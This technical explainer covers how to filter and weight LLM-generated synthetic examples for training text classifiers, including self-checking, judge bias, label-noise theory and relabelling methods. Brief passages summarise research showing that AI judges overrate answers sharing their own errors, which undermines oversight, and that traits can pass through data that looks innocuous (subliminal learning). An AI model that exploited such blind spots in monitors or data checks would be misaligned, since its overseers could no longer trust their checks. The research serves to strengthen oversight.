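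The selectors rank in the same order by measured breakdown point. To calculate these points, Feng and colleagues replaced "correct" and "wrong" with a score for how closely each summary matched the human one. In their explanation, how good a selector is depends on how well the generator matches the truth, how well the selector matches the truth, and how well the two match each other. Llama-3 was better at the task but matched Llama-2's writing less closely. They also suggest that Llama-2 tended to select summaries that were easy to learn from, which helped when the training set was small.

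A developer should therefore measure a checker's keep rates on the texts it will check, rather than assume that the more accurate model will be the better checker. But the result is weaker evidence about questions a model writes itself, because Llama-2 was choosing among real articles, seven-eighths of which were not in the generator's training data. Feng and colleagues note that these articles brought in new information, which is how the new model could surpass the generator without outside help. Self-written questions have no such outside source. In the eigenvalue search, where the network only chose between answers for the same matrix, its own selection brought no improvement.

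## Whether a model notices its own mistakes

Whether a model repeats a labelling mistake when it checks its own text depends on why it made the mistake.

### Slips and wrong beliefs

Some wrong labels result from random sampling. Suppose a model is writing a question whose answer should be a location, and it samples "How" as the first word even though "Where" was far more likely. It continues from "How" and produces "How high is Mount Etna?", whose answer is a number. The risk adds up over a sentence. If each of ten words has a 2% chance of changing the question's class, about 18% of the questions (1 − 0.98¹⁰) end up with the wrong label. During the check, the model has the finished question and only has to name its class, so it will usually catch the mistake if it can recognize location questions.

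Other labels are wrong because the model misunderstands what a class means. Suppose a model takes all sarcasm for praise. When asked for a positive film review, it may write "Just what the world needed, another sequel", and the check will keep that review because the model labels it positive again. The check will also discard a sarcastic review that someone has correctly labelled negative. Repeating the check doesn't help, because the model makes the same mistake each time.

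### Writing an answer and judging it

Models can reject their own answers even when those answers are right. In 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023), Li, Shrivastava and colleagues measured how often a model's verdict on an answer matched what it had been asked to write. They asked for a wrong answer half the time in some tasks and shuffled the options in others, so a model could not score well by always giving the same verdict. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time and Alpaca-30B, an open model, 60%. GPT-4 reached 95% on factual questions but 62% on arithmetic puzzles.

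A model whose checks always matched its earlier answers would approve every label, including the wrong ones, so consistency does not guarantee accuracy. On factual questions, though, the consistent answers scored about 10% higher than the inconsistent ones.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca on only the consistent pairs of answers and verdicts, which improved both its answers and its verdicts on average. The gains were less reliable for the 7-billion-parameter version, which scored 85% at judging whether a reply was harmful after this training, compared with 90% after training on unfiltered pairs. Li and colleagues suggest that a weak model's answers and verdicts are too poor for agreement between them to mean much.

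Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested whether models are better at judging answers than at producing them. Fourteen models each wrote several answers to a question and then chose the best. In all but two comparisons, the chosen answers showed no statistically reliable improvement over answers picked at random from the same set. The table shows those two exceptions, followed by two typical results.

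| Model and task | Accuracy of a random answer | Accuracy of the model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, trivia | 53.2% | 56.4% |
| GPT-3.5, trivia | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, school mathematics | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat, school mathematics | 28.3% | 22.8% |

They then made the wrong answers easier to spot. For trivia, they replaced them with correct answers to other questions, and for mathematics they multiplied or divided them by 100. The models chose better after these changes, and on trivia their choices beat random picks by a large margin. So a model can reject an answer that is plainly out of place, but it often fails to reject a plausible wrong answer that it wrote itself.

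This may explain why the check worked so well on TREC. A question about the Father of Geometry clearly does not belong among location questions, much like an answer borrowed from another question. Patwa and colleagues did not sort the errors by cause, but most of the wrong labels before filtering were probably slips, and wrong beliefs may account for a larger share of those that remained.

These models are all old, but the question is still open. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that self-improvement methods usually assume that models check better than they generate, and cites cases where they generated better than they checked. Researchers are still training models to make their generating and checking agree. With the method in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026), a measure of how well a generator's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones rose by up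 to 7.3 points.

### Preference for its own text

A model might also approve its own text because it is biased towards its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between two summaries of the same article. Each model favoured its own summaries over those by people and, on the whole, over those by the other models. GPT-4 also recognised its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries, the better a model recognised them, the more it preferred them.

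However, swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time, so the researchers averaged over both orders.

Newer work suggests that much of this apparent favouritism is an inability to judge. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where a judge's own answer was wrong or worse than a rival's. It measured how much probability the judge gave to its own answer, then replaced that answer with an equally poor one from another model. If the judge favoured itself, the replacement should have received a lower probability.

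Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. On the news summaries, GPT-4 supported its own inferior summaries less than those of other models. Some bias remained, as in the largest Qwen2.5 model, which gave its own wrong MMLU answers a probability of 62%, 19 points above the control.

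Measurements on recent models vary just as much. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in every model it tested as a judge of medical answers, but the amount depended on the measure. Terra, a GPT judge, ranked its own answer above 93.7% of competing ones, yet was the judge most biased against itself on a score-based measure. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a small Gemma model overrated its own health answers by nearly 11 points, while Llama models showed no strong preference for theirs.

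The bias matters less for reclassifying a text than for accepting or rejecting it. In all of these studies, models judged how good a text was, whereas a model that reclassifies a question only has to identify what the question asks for. The Gemma and Llama study also found comparatively little bias on criteria that were easier to verify. The larger problem for the developer, which Roytburg and colleagues isolated, is that a model judges a case poorly when it gets that case wrong itself, whoever wrote the answer.

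### Changing the prompt

The easiest remedy is to have the model check its examples in a separate prompt, because models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls this the self-correction blind spot and reports it at 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), it averaged 64.5% over 14 open models, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of these errors. Patwa and colleagues already avoid the problem because their checking prompt presents the question as a new text to classify.

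An accept-or-reject check may work better if it asks about one quality at a time. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, paired answers that two other models had scored as almost equal, so a judge had little reason to prefer its own. More capable models were not reliably less biased. Having the judge compare the answers on separate qualities reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. For the TREC questions, a developer could ask separately whether the text is a sensible question and whether its answer is a place.

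The evidence on having the model reason before it gives a verdict is mixed. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, the results were inconsistent, and Qwen models often became more biased.

These changes give the model no new information about the classes, but new labelled examples can if they cover the right cases. Jiang and colleagues found little improvement when they doubled and tripled the number of examples in the judging prompt, but they did not choose those examples to correct a particular mistake. The developer can look for such mistakes by removing each of the 24 labelled questions from the checking prompt in turn and having the model classify it. If the model's answer differs from the label, the model may be wrong about what belongs in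 a class.

### Why a different model may make the same mistakes

A second model can catch the first model's errors only if it doesn't share them. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

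A judge that makes the same mistakes as the model it is judging approves too many of that model's answers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models judged whether 39 models' answers to exam questions were correct, without seeing the solutions. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 approved 71% of the answers from the 7-billion-parameter version and 67% of those from a large Llama model. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

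Model family did not fully explain this. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Goel and colleagues also compared more than 100 open models and found that mistakes have become more alike across developers as models have improved. Replacing one strong model with another may therefore provide less independence than it would have a few years ago.

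A stronger checker can still be worthwhile because it has more knowledge. *SynthLLM* (Panahi, Kelleher and Nedumpozhimana, 2026) used a smaller model to write texts in Farsi and a stronger one to label them, producing 100,000 examples of how two sentences are related. Classifiers trained on labels from Aya-23-35B, an open model, were about as good as those trained on labels from GPT-4o-mini, so the stronger model need not be commercial. But the comparison of Llama-2 and Llama-3 on news summaries showed that accuracy alone does not make a good checker.

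A checker trained on human labels, like the independent model that Monfared and colleagues used to judge their reviews, has information that the generator may lack. The developer with 24 questions has too few labels to train such a checker, but one may already exist for a common task such as sentiment classification.

The choice of model also affects how the developer evaluates the finished classifier. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes how a judge model can overrate a student model when the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data. If the developer also uses the generator to label the test questions, a mistake that the generator and classifier share will count as correct. Testing on real questions with human labels avoids this.

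### Several models and a human reader

Adding more checkers has the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer.

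If *k* models make mistakes with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. With *k* at 9 and *r* at 0.39, this is 2.2. However many models join, the number cannot exceed 1/*r*, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 points.

All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their mistakes were independent. In about half of the mistakes on those pairs, the model wrongly answered "contradiction", so the errors followed a pattern that all the models shared. Rewording the prompt or reversing the label order made no difference, and having the models reason first made their mistakes slightly more alike. People disagree on many of the pairs, but even on the easiest ones, the nine models' votes were equivalent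 to only 2.7 independent votes.

A developer can use a panel more strictly by keeping only the texts on which every model agrees. The nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, while the best single model was wrong on 28% of all pairs. Requiring agreement lowers the error rate, but it discards about two-thirds of the data. If their errors had been independent, the models would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of the pairs they agreed on.

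A second check may also add almost nothing to the first. *PADMÉ* (2026) used two model filters in turn on synthetic pairs of AI agents' actions, with the better action in each pair labelled. People then judged a sample. The published percentages imply that 110 of 150 pairs had correct labels before filtering. This table gives the implied keep rates.

| Filter | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept |
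|---|---|---|
| First | 96 of 110 (87%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| Second | 88 of 96 (92%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |

The first filter removed more than half of the wrong labels. The second kept right and wrong labels at nearly the same rate, so it did little better than discarding pairs at random. However, it rejected only ten pairs, too few for a firm conclusion.

*Self-supervised Data Augmentation for Text Classification in Low-Data Settings* (Ding, Wang and Spitz, 2026) uses several models to propose and review new training examples. On six classification tasks with little data, accuracy averaged 0.97 points higher than with the best earlier ways of adding examples. The gain is small given that the method runs several models, and it reflects the whole system rather than the review alone.

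A human reader is the most independent checker available, and could read the developer's 126 synthetic questions in about 20 minutes at ten seconds each. For a larger set, the person can read a random sample. If 5% of the questions share an error, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The sample should be drawn before filtering, and the person should label the questions before seeing the check's verdicts. The developer can then count how many correct and how many wrong labels the check kept. Kim and colleagues likewise advise using true labels to calibrate each pairing of model and judge.

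### Social bias as a shared error

Social bias can pass the check even when every label is correct. Suppose a company sorts messages into complaints and enquiries, and the model associates a certain dialect with complaining. It writes 100 messages of each kind and uses the dialect in 30 complaints but only 10 enquiries, so 75% of the dialect messages are complaints. When it checks them, it keeps 27 of the 30 dialect complaints but discards half of the dialect enquiries because it mistakes them for complaints. Of the 32 dialect messages that remain, 84% are complaints.

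The check strengthens the bias by removing messages in the dialect that aren't complaints. A classifier trained on the remaining messages is then more likely to treat the dialect as a sign of a complaint, even though a person who reads them will find no wrong labels. Checking with a different model may have the same effect if that model learned the same association.

*Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) studied how gender and cultural bias in model-written data affects the models trained on it. The researchers varied the share of biased text over ten tasks and describe the results as complex, so a developer cannot assume that a little bias in the data will have only a small effect. The developer can test for bias more directly by comparing how often the check keeps examples for different groups, and by rewriting a message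 in another dialect, or changing the names in it, to see whether its predicted class changes.

### Traits that no single text reveals

Some influences may not be visible in the text at all. Cloud, Le and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning*, 2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had no apparent connection to owls. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models.

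Neither a model nor a person can be relied on to stop this just by reading the text. Patwa and colleagues' procedure meets the condition for it, because the same model writes the examples and learns from them. The risk is probably small in the first round, since the generator has no traits that the student lacks, except any the prompt brings out. It would be greater if the developer used a generator already fine-tuned for another purpose, because the student might pick up habits unrelated to the task. The developer would have to look for those habits in the trained model's behaviour.

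## How strict the filter should be

A developer who has chosen a checker still has to decide how strict the filter should be. Suppose the model writes "Which country won the 1998 World Cup?" as a location question. In the check, it gives "location" a probability of 0.70 and "person" 0.25, perhaps because a team of people won. The location label is correct, and a filter that only requires the checker's most probable label to match the original keeps the example. A filter that requires the original label to have a probability of at least 0.90 discards it, along with some wrongly labeled examples that the first filter would keep.

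### What a filter can measure

Filtering by agreement with the intended label takes one extra classification per text. This filter has no threshold, so the developer can't make it stricter or more lenient.

A developer with access to the model's token probabilities can set a cutoff at any level for the probability of the intended label. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that spell a class name, then divides by the total for all the class names. If "location" gets 0.42 and the six class names together get 0.60, with the rest going to words like "place", the normalised probability is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. Normalising separated right answers from wrong ones better on every model and task tested. Without token probabilities, the developer can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science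 Measurement* (2026) warns that such numbers are often inaccurate and vary with the prompt.

A third option is to classify each text several times, with different examples in the prompt, and keep it only if enough of the votes agree on its label, such as eight out of ten. This works without token probabilities, but ten votes take ten model calls per text instead of one. The model also tends to repeat its mistakes across votes, and *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) treats repeated judgements of one text as correlated.

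Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the classes:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*).

With two classes, ranking examples by entropy is the same as ranking them by the higher probability. With six classes, the rankings can differ. If the model gives one class 0.6 and a second class 0.4, the entropy is 0.97 bits, but if it gives one class 0.6 and the other five 0.08 each, the entropy is 1.90 bits. Entropy ignores the intended label, so it is also low when the model gives nearly all the probability to "person" for a question meant to be a "location" example. A developer should therefore use entropy only alongside a check that the model's label agrees with the intended one.

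A filter based on distance to real examples doesn't rely on the language model's judgement. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The filter then keeps candidates that lie near the real examples of their class. This suits classes that differ by topic, but on TREC, "How long is the Nile?" may lie close to "Where is the Nile?" even though they belong to different classes. With only four real questions per class, the filter may also favour near-copies of those four.

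### When the model's confidence is wrong

A probability threshold works as intended only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that 90% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.9 are correct (*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, 2026). Language models tend to be overconfident, so a developer who sets the threshold at 0.9 to limit wrong labels to one in ten may get many more. If the model gives almost every answer a confidence of 0.99, the filter removes almost nothing.

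Calibration varies widely between models. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) measured the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy for 19 language models on 15 tasks. On the median task, the gap was about 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5, and more than 15 for each of the other 16.

Temperature scaling can correct overconfidence by dividing the model's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. But *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out that this requires true labels that the developer has set aside, and with 24 questions there are few to set aside. The developer can avoid this problem by ranking the candidates by confidence and keeping the top half, whatever their probabilities. This works as long as the model tends to be more confident when it is right. Ranking within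 each class is safer, because a single ranking could remove most of a class that is difficult for the model.

### What wrong labels cost

Suppose a share *η* (eta) of the labels in a two-class training set are wrong at random. A perfect classifier disagrees with a share *η* of them. A classifier that is wrong on a share *ε* of the texts disagrees with *η* + *ε*(1 − 2*η*), because some of its mistakes happen to match wrong labels. The gap between the two is *ε*(1 − 2*η*), compared with *ε* when the labels are clean. The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows roughly as the inverse square of its size, so noise multiplies that number by about

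1/(1 − 2*η*)².

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) presents a theorem by Angluin and Laird that relies on this gap. With enough examples, the correct classifier almost certainly disagrees with fewer of the noisy labels than any bad one. Better learning methods can't, in general, remove the need for extra examples. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound on the number of examples with the same factor, which applies even to learners that use quantum computers.

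By the same formula, *N* noisy examples are worth about *N*(1 − 2*η*)² clean ones. The table applies this to 1,000 candidates, 25% of which have wrong labels. As before, *φ* and *ψ* are the shares of correct and wrong labels that the filter keeps.

| Filter | Examples kept | Wrong labels among them | Worth in clean examples | Worth of every 100 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 25% | 250 | 25 |
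| Lenient (*φ* = 0.95, *ψ* = 0.40) | 813 | 12% | 462 | 57 |
| Moderate (*φ* = 0.60, *ψ* = 0.05) | 463 | 2.7% | 414 | 89 |
| Very strict (*φ* = 0.20, *ψ* = 0.005) | 151 | 0.8% | 146 | 97 |

The classifier does best with the lenient filter, although one in eight of the labels that filter keeps is wrong. The very strict filter keeps almost no wrong labels, but the classifier does worse than with no filter, because the strict filter discards four-fifths of the correct examples to remove the last few errors.

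The same formula can help set the threshold. If a developer adds ten doubtful examples to 100 clean ones, the set is worth about 102 clean examples when each doubtful one has a 20% chance of being wrong, and about 98 when the chance is 30%. The break-even point is close to 25%, so a developer with a fixed pool of candidates and a well-calibrated model would set the threshold near 0.75.

### What the formula leaves out

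A model can always write more candidates, and with about 3,200 the very strict filter would match what the lenient one gets from 1,000. If the developer fills a fixed quota, as Patwa and colleagues did, the last column of the table matters most, and stricter filters do better on it.

This assumes that new candidates can replace the discarded ones. Suppose 80% of the correctly labelled location questions begin with "Where". A strict filter keeps 24% of those but only 4% of the others, which are harder for the model. Its overall *φ* is 0.20, as in the table, but the share of questions that don't begin with "Where" falls from 20% to 4%. Generating more candidates doesn't change that share, and a classifier trained on the result may learn little more than to look for "Where".

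Some filters therefore test for variety as well as correctness. *FaithLens* (2025), a system for detecting claims that a document does not support, adds a diversity test because filtering for correct labels can leave data concentrated on certain patterns. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Clarity*, select examples for chatbot requests by diversity and authenticity, and report better classifiers from fewer examples. But a variety filter can also be too strict. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), discarding texts with similarity above 0.85 left only 197 training examples about education. Raising the limit to 0.90 solved the problem.

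The formula also assumes random noise, but language models make patterned mistakes. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained BERT on a nine-class dataset with about half of its labels wrong. BERT scored 65.1% when the errors were spread evenly over the other classes and 51.6% when Llama 3 had made them. It scored 41.0% when every wrong label was the next class in the list after the correct one. If a filter removes scattered errors but keeps patterned ones, the remaining examples are worth less than the table indicates.

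### Tests of moderate and strict filters

Experiments on real test data tend to favour moderate filters. Aperstein and Apartsin (2026), in *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, had a small GPT model write 10,000 reviews of university courses, each with one to three labels, such as a negative opinion of the workload. Another GPT model scored each review for faithfulness, the share of its labels that the text supported. The researchers then trained BERT on different subsets of the reviews and measured its error in judging sentiment in real student feedback.

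| Training reviews | Number | Average faithfulness | Sentiment error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best quarter | 2,500 | 1.00 | 0.389 |
| Best half | 5,000 | 0.91 | 0.356 |
| Random half | 5,000 | 0.59 | 0.411 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.58 | 0.351 |
| Worst quarter | 2,500 | 0.04 | 0.710 |

The best half did about as well as the full set and better than a random half. The best quarter did worse than the best half despite its perfect scores, probably because it was smaller. None of these sets left out only the worst quarter. Doing so might have worked better still, since those reviews were so harmful on their own.

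They also measured how often the checker kept real reviews with human labels, after deliberately making some of the labels wrong. It kept 69% of the reviews with correct labels and 11% to 13% of those with wrong ones. At those rates, 1,000 candidates in the two-class example above would be as useful as about 430 clean examples, which falls between the results for the lenient and moderate filters.

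Filtering by distance gave a similar result. In *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification*, Schindler and Ruz (2026) generated three times as many texts as they needed and kept those closest to the real examples of their class. They compared this with SMOTE, an older method that creates new points between the embeddings of real examples. With ten real examples per class, macro F1 was 67.2% with SMOTE and 72.1% with filtering when they also gave closer texts more weight. With 50 per class, the advantage was less than one percentage point.

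In a separate test, Schindler and Ruz added candidates in order of distance. Using all of them beat SMOTE by 2.22 points, and using only the closest half beat it by 2.74, so most of the gain came from adding generated text rather than from filtering it. They conclude that roughly half of the candidates were harmful noise, but a difference of half a point is weak support for that.

The strictest filter required each text to pass two tests. In the task of finding names in text, it rejected every candidate in six of nine settings. The simple distance filter helped most on datasets with six classes, where it gained 5.4 points over SMOTE. It lost a point on a dataset with 77 classes, which lie too close together for distance to separate them.

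*Let Training Guide Selection* (Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues, 2026) measures usefulness more directly. Its system, FROST, computes each synthetic example's gradient, which is the direction in which the example would shift the model's weights, and compares it with the average gradient of real examples. If the two point the same way, a small training step on the synthetic example should also reduce errors on real data. FROST first scores examples in batches. If a batch's average score is moderate, FROST keeps the whole batch. Otherwise, it removes individual examples with unusually low or high scores.

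In a test of FROST on turning questions into database queries, training on real examples alone gave 57.1% accuracy, and adding all the synthetic ones gave 64.8%. FROST reached 65.7% after dropping 20% of the synthetic examples, while dropping 20% at random gave 64.1%. A stricter version that rejected whole batches dropped 80% of the synthetic data and did worse than the full method. On image classification, FROST gained 0.6 to 1.1 points by dropping about a quarter of the synthetic images.

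In a short test on images, batches with moderate scores were better to train on than batches with very high scores. The very high-scoring batches gave an early lead, but after 30 steps accuracy was 57.2% with them and 59.9% with the moderate ones. Wu and colleagues did not test text classification, and their database experiment used 8,659 real examples to set the direction, so an average over 24 questions would be much less reliable.

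The filters that did well in these tests kept between about a third and four-fifths of the candidates. The right share for another task depends on how many labels are wrong. On TREC, the agreement check alone may keep only about 46%, so adding a high probability threshold could easily make the filter too strict.

### Entropy against repeated labelling

Two filters that keep the same share of examples can find different errors. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, used a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to label real texts and trained RoBERTa, a network similar to BERT, on the labels. They tried two ways of finding doubtful labels, which they replaced with human labels instead of discarding the texts. One method chose the labels with the highest entropy. The other labelled each text several times, with different examples in the prompt,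 and chose the texts whose label changed. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Labels | Film reviews | Product categories | Political manifestos | Toxic tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 93.8 | 96.3 | 83.6 | 91.1 |
| Model | 93.0 | 92.7 | 71.5 | 83.9 |
| Model, high-entropy labels replaced | 93.3 | 91.8 | 71.1 | 81.6 |
| Model, changing labels replaced | 93.5 | 95.1 | 81.6 | 89.2 |

In Lu and Smith's results, repeated labelling recovered 57% to 84% of the gap to human labels, while the entropy method lowered accuracy on three of the four datasets. They summarise the two methods as recovering 60% to 75% of the gap, which understates the difference between them. The entropy method's losses may be random variation between training runs, since replacing model labels with human ones can't add errors. The method did raise macro F1, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones,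 on three datasets.

Repeated labelling looks like the better way to find mistakes, although it may also have added more human labels. A developer who discards doubtful texts gets no replacement labels, so would probably benefit less. Lu and Smith found that both Qwen and the classifier trained on its labels did worst on rare classes, where the developer has the fewest examples to lose.

### Relabelling borderline examples

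Discarding texts with doubtful labels wastes them, so *PromptMix* relabels them instead. It also tests whether borderline examples are worth generating. Given two real examples per class, GPT-3.5 wrote 50 TREC questions for each class, either as ordinary examples or as mixtures of two classes. It then relabelled them all, and BERT was trained on the relabelled questions.

| TREC questions | Labels changed | Accuracy with intended labels | Accuracy with new labels |
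|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 70.1% | 71.6% |
| Mixtures of two classes | 34% | 63.3% | 73.7% |

The borderline questions produced the worse classifier with their intended labels but the better one after relabeling. The better classifier scored within a point of GPT-3.5's own 74.4%.

Relabelling, however, needs a more accurate checker than discarding does. If Vicuna classified its own questions with 60% accuracy, relabelling all of them would leave 40% with wrong labels, compared with 26% before. Discarding the mismatches instead would leave under 5% of the remaining questions with wrong labels, assuming independent mistakes.

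### Learned weights

A developer can give doubtful examples less weight in training instead of removing them. The reasoning behind the noise formula implies that an example with a 25% chance of a wrong label should have half the weight of one whose label is certainly correct.

SunGen, the system in *Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning*, learns a weight for each example without human labels. Every example starts with a weight of 0.5. SunGen trains a small classifier on the weighted examples, tests it on a separate synthetic set, and adjusts the weights to improve the test score. It repeats this 50 times.

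The test set also contains wrong labels, so the score has to be one that they can't easily distort. SunGen uses a loss, or penalty, whose values for all the possible labels add up to a constant, *C*. With two classes, if the true label gives a loss of *ℓ*, the wrong one gives *C* − *ℓ*. When a share *η* of labels are wrong at random, the average is

(1 − *η*)*ℓ* + *η*(*C* − *ℓ*) = (1 − 2*η*)*ℓ* + *ηC*.

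As long as *η* is below 0.5, anything that lowers the true loss also lowers the noisy one. The table compares SunGen with a filter that removes examples with low predicted confidence. It shows the accuracy of an LSTM trained on synthetic reviews and tested on real ones.

| Method | IMDb | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 71.5% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| Confidence filter | 80.0% | 70.4% | 76.9% |
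| Learned weights | 84.1% | 84.2% | 89.1% |

The confidence filter helped on IMDb but lowered accuracy by 8 to 10 points on the other two datasets. The learned weights helped on all three. On Amazon, the labels of 84% of the 10,000 highest-weighted texts matched the predictions of a classifier trained on real data, compared with 94% for the unfiltered texts. Some of the highly weighted texts were probably hard cases that this classifier got wrong. Correctness scores are therefore an imperfect guide to usefulness. A test on patents, discussed in the next section, also showed only a weak link between judges' scores and usefulness.

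Across eight tasks, SunGen raised average accuracy by 7.3 points for the LSTM but only 2.8 points for DistilBERT, a small pre-trained network, possibly because pre-trained networks resist noise better. SunGen also learned from 200,000 synthetic examples per task. The developer's 126 examples would give it little evidence for setting each example's weight.

### Correcting labels from similar texts

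SiDyP, built by Ye and colleagues, estimates a new label for a text from its neighbours' labels. It first trains BERT on the noisy labels and tracks each text's position in the embedding space. Texts that stay far from others with the same label are suspect. SiDyP then weights the candidate labels by their share among the nearest trusted texts. If eight neighbours are "person" questions and two are "location" questions, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A second model learns to recover true labels from noisy ones, and its predictions update the weights during training.

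Llama 3, given examples in its prompt, labelled about 5,000 real TREC questions. Its accuracy on the test set was 84.0%. BERT trained directly on its labels scored 77.7%, and SiDyP raised this to 85.6%, slightly above Llama 3. On the nine-class dataset where about half of Llama 3's labels were wrong, SiDyP raised accuracy from 51.6% to 64.3%. Like any method that averages over neighbours, SiDyP can't be expected to fix errors that follow a pattern.

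For a small dataset, a person can review the examples that the check rejects and correct any wrong labels. In the worked TREC example, the check rejects about 146 questions before the quota is full, and reading them would take about 25 minutes. About 80 of them would already have correct labels, including some that are hard for the model to classify.

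## Fine-tuning on a mix of real and synthetic examples

Even a well-chosen filter leaves some wrong labels in the training set. How much harm they do depends partly on how long the developer trains the classifier, because a network usually learns the general patterns in its data first and memorises the exceptions later.

### How a model learns wrong labels

Suppose the training set has 100 questions that ask for a person, 90 labelled "person" and 10 wrongly labelled "location". If the model gives "person" a probability of *q* for all of them, each correct label pushes the score for "person" up in proportion to 1 − *q*, and each wrong one pushes it down in proportion to *q*. Early in training, when *q* is 1/6, the correct labels push with a total strength of 90 × 0.83 = 75 and the wrong ones with 10 × 0.17 = 1.7. When *q* reaches 0.9, the totals are 90 × 0.1 = 9 and 10 × 0.9 = 9, so they cancel.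 After that, the model can fit the data better only by treating the ten mislabelled questions differently from the rest.

If the noise is random, the model has to memorise each of the ten from its wording, which takes many more passes. A developer who stops training before that gets a classifier that answers "person" for all 100. If the noise is patterned, for example if all ten ask who founded a city, the model can learn the false rule about as easily as a true one, so stopping early may not help.

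*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) traces the idea of early learning to a 2020 paper by Liu and colleagues, which used it to argue for early stopping. In 2022, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei fine-tuned BERT on noisy labels to recognise names and found three phases: fitting, settling and memorisation.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on arithmetic problems, some with wrong answers. One training example gave 3012 + 2473 as 7143. By step 4,000, the model answered nearly all the mislabelled problems correctly, although it had seen only wrong answers to them. It later memorised the wrong answers but still solved almost all new problems. Memorising scattered errors therefore doesn't always damage a model's performance on new examples, at least when the rule is as regular as addition.

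Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, gives a theory of when a model fine-tuned with LoRA starts to memorise wrong labels. In a simplified version of training, the time before memorisation begins is proportional to log(1/*η*), where *η* is the share of wrong labels. Lowering *η* from 25% to 5% would slightly more than double that time. Steele then trained DistilBERT with LoRA on AG News stories, 30% of which had random wrong labels. The loss on correctly labelled stories fell quickly, while the loss on mislabelled ones levelled off before falling. Memorisation began sooner at higher LoRA ranks.

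Steele also proves that LoRA can't fit every possible set of labels once the number of examples exceeds *r*(*d* + *k* − *r*), where *r* is the rank and the original matrix is *d* by *k*. For rank 8 and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that is 65,472 examples. The developer has only 150, so the proof doesn't rule out LoRA fitting whatever labels those examples have, including wrong ones.

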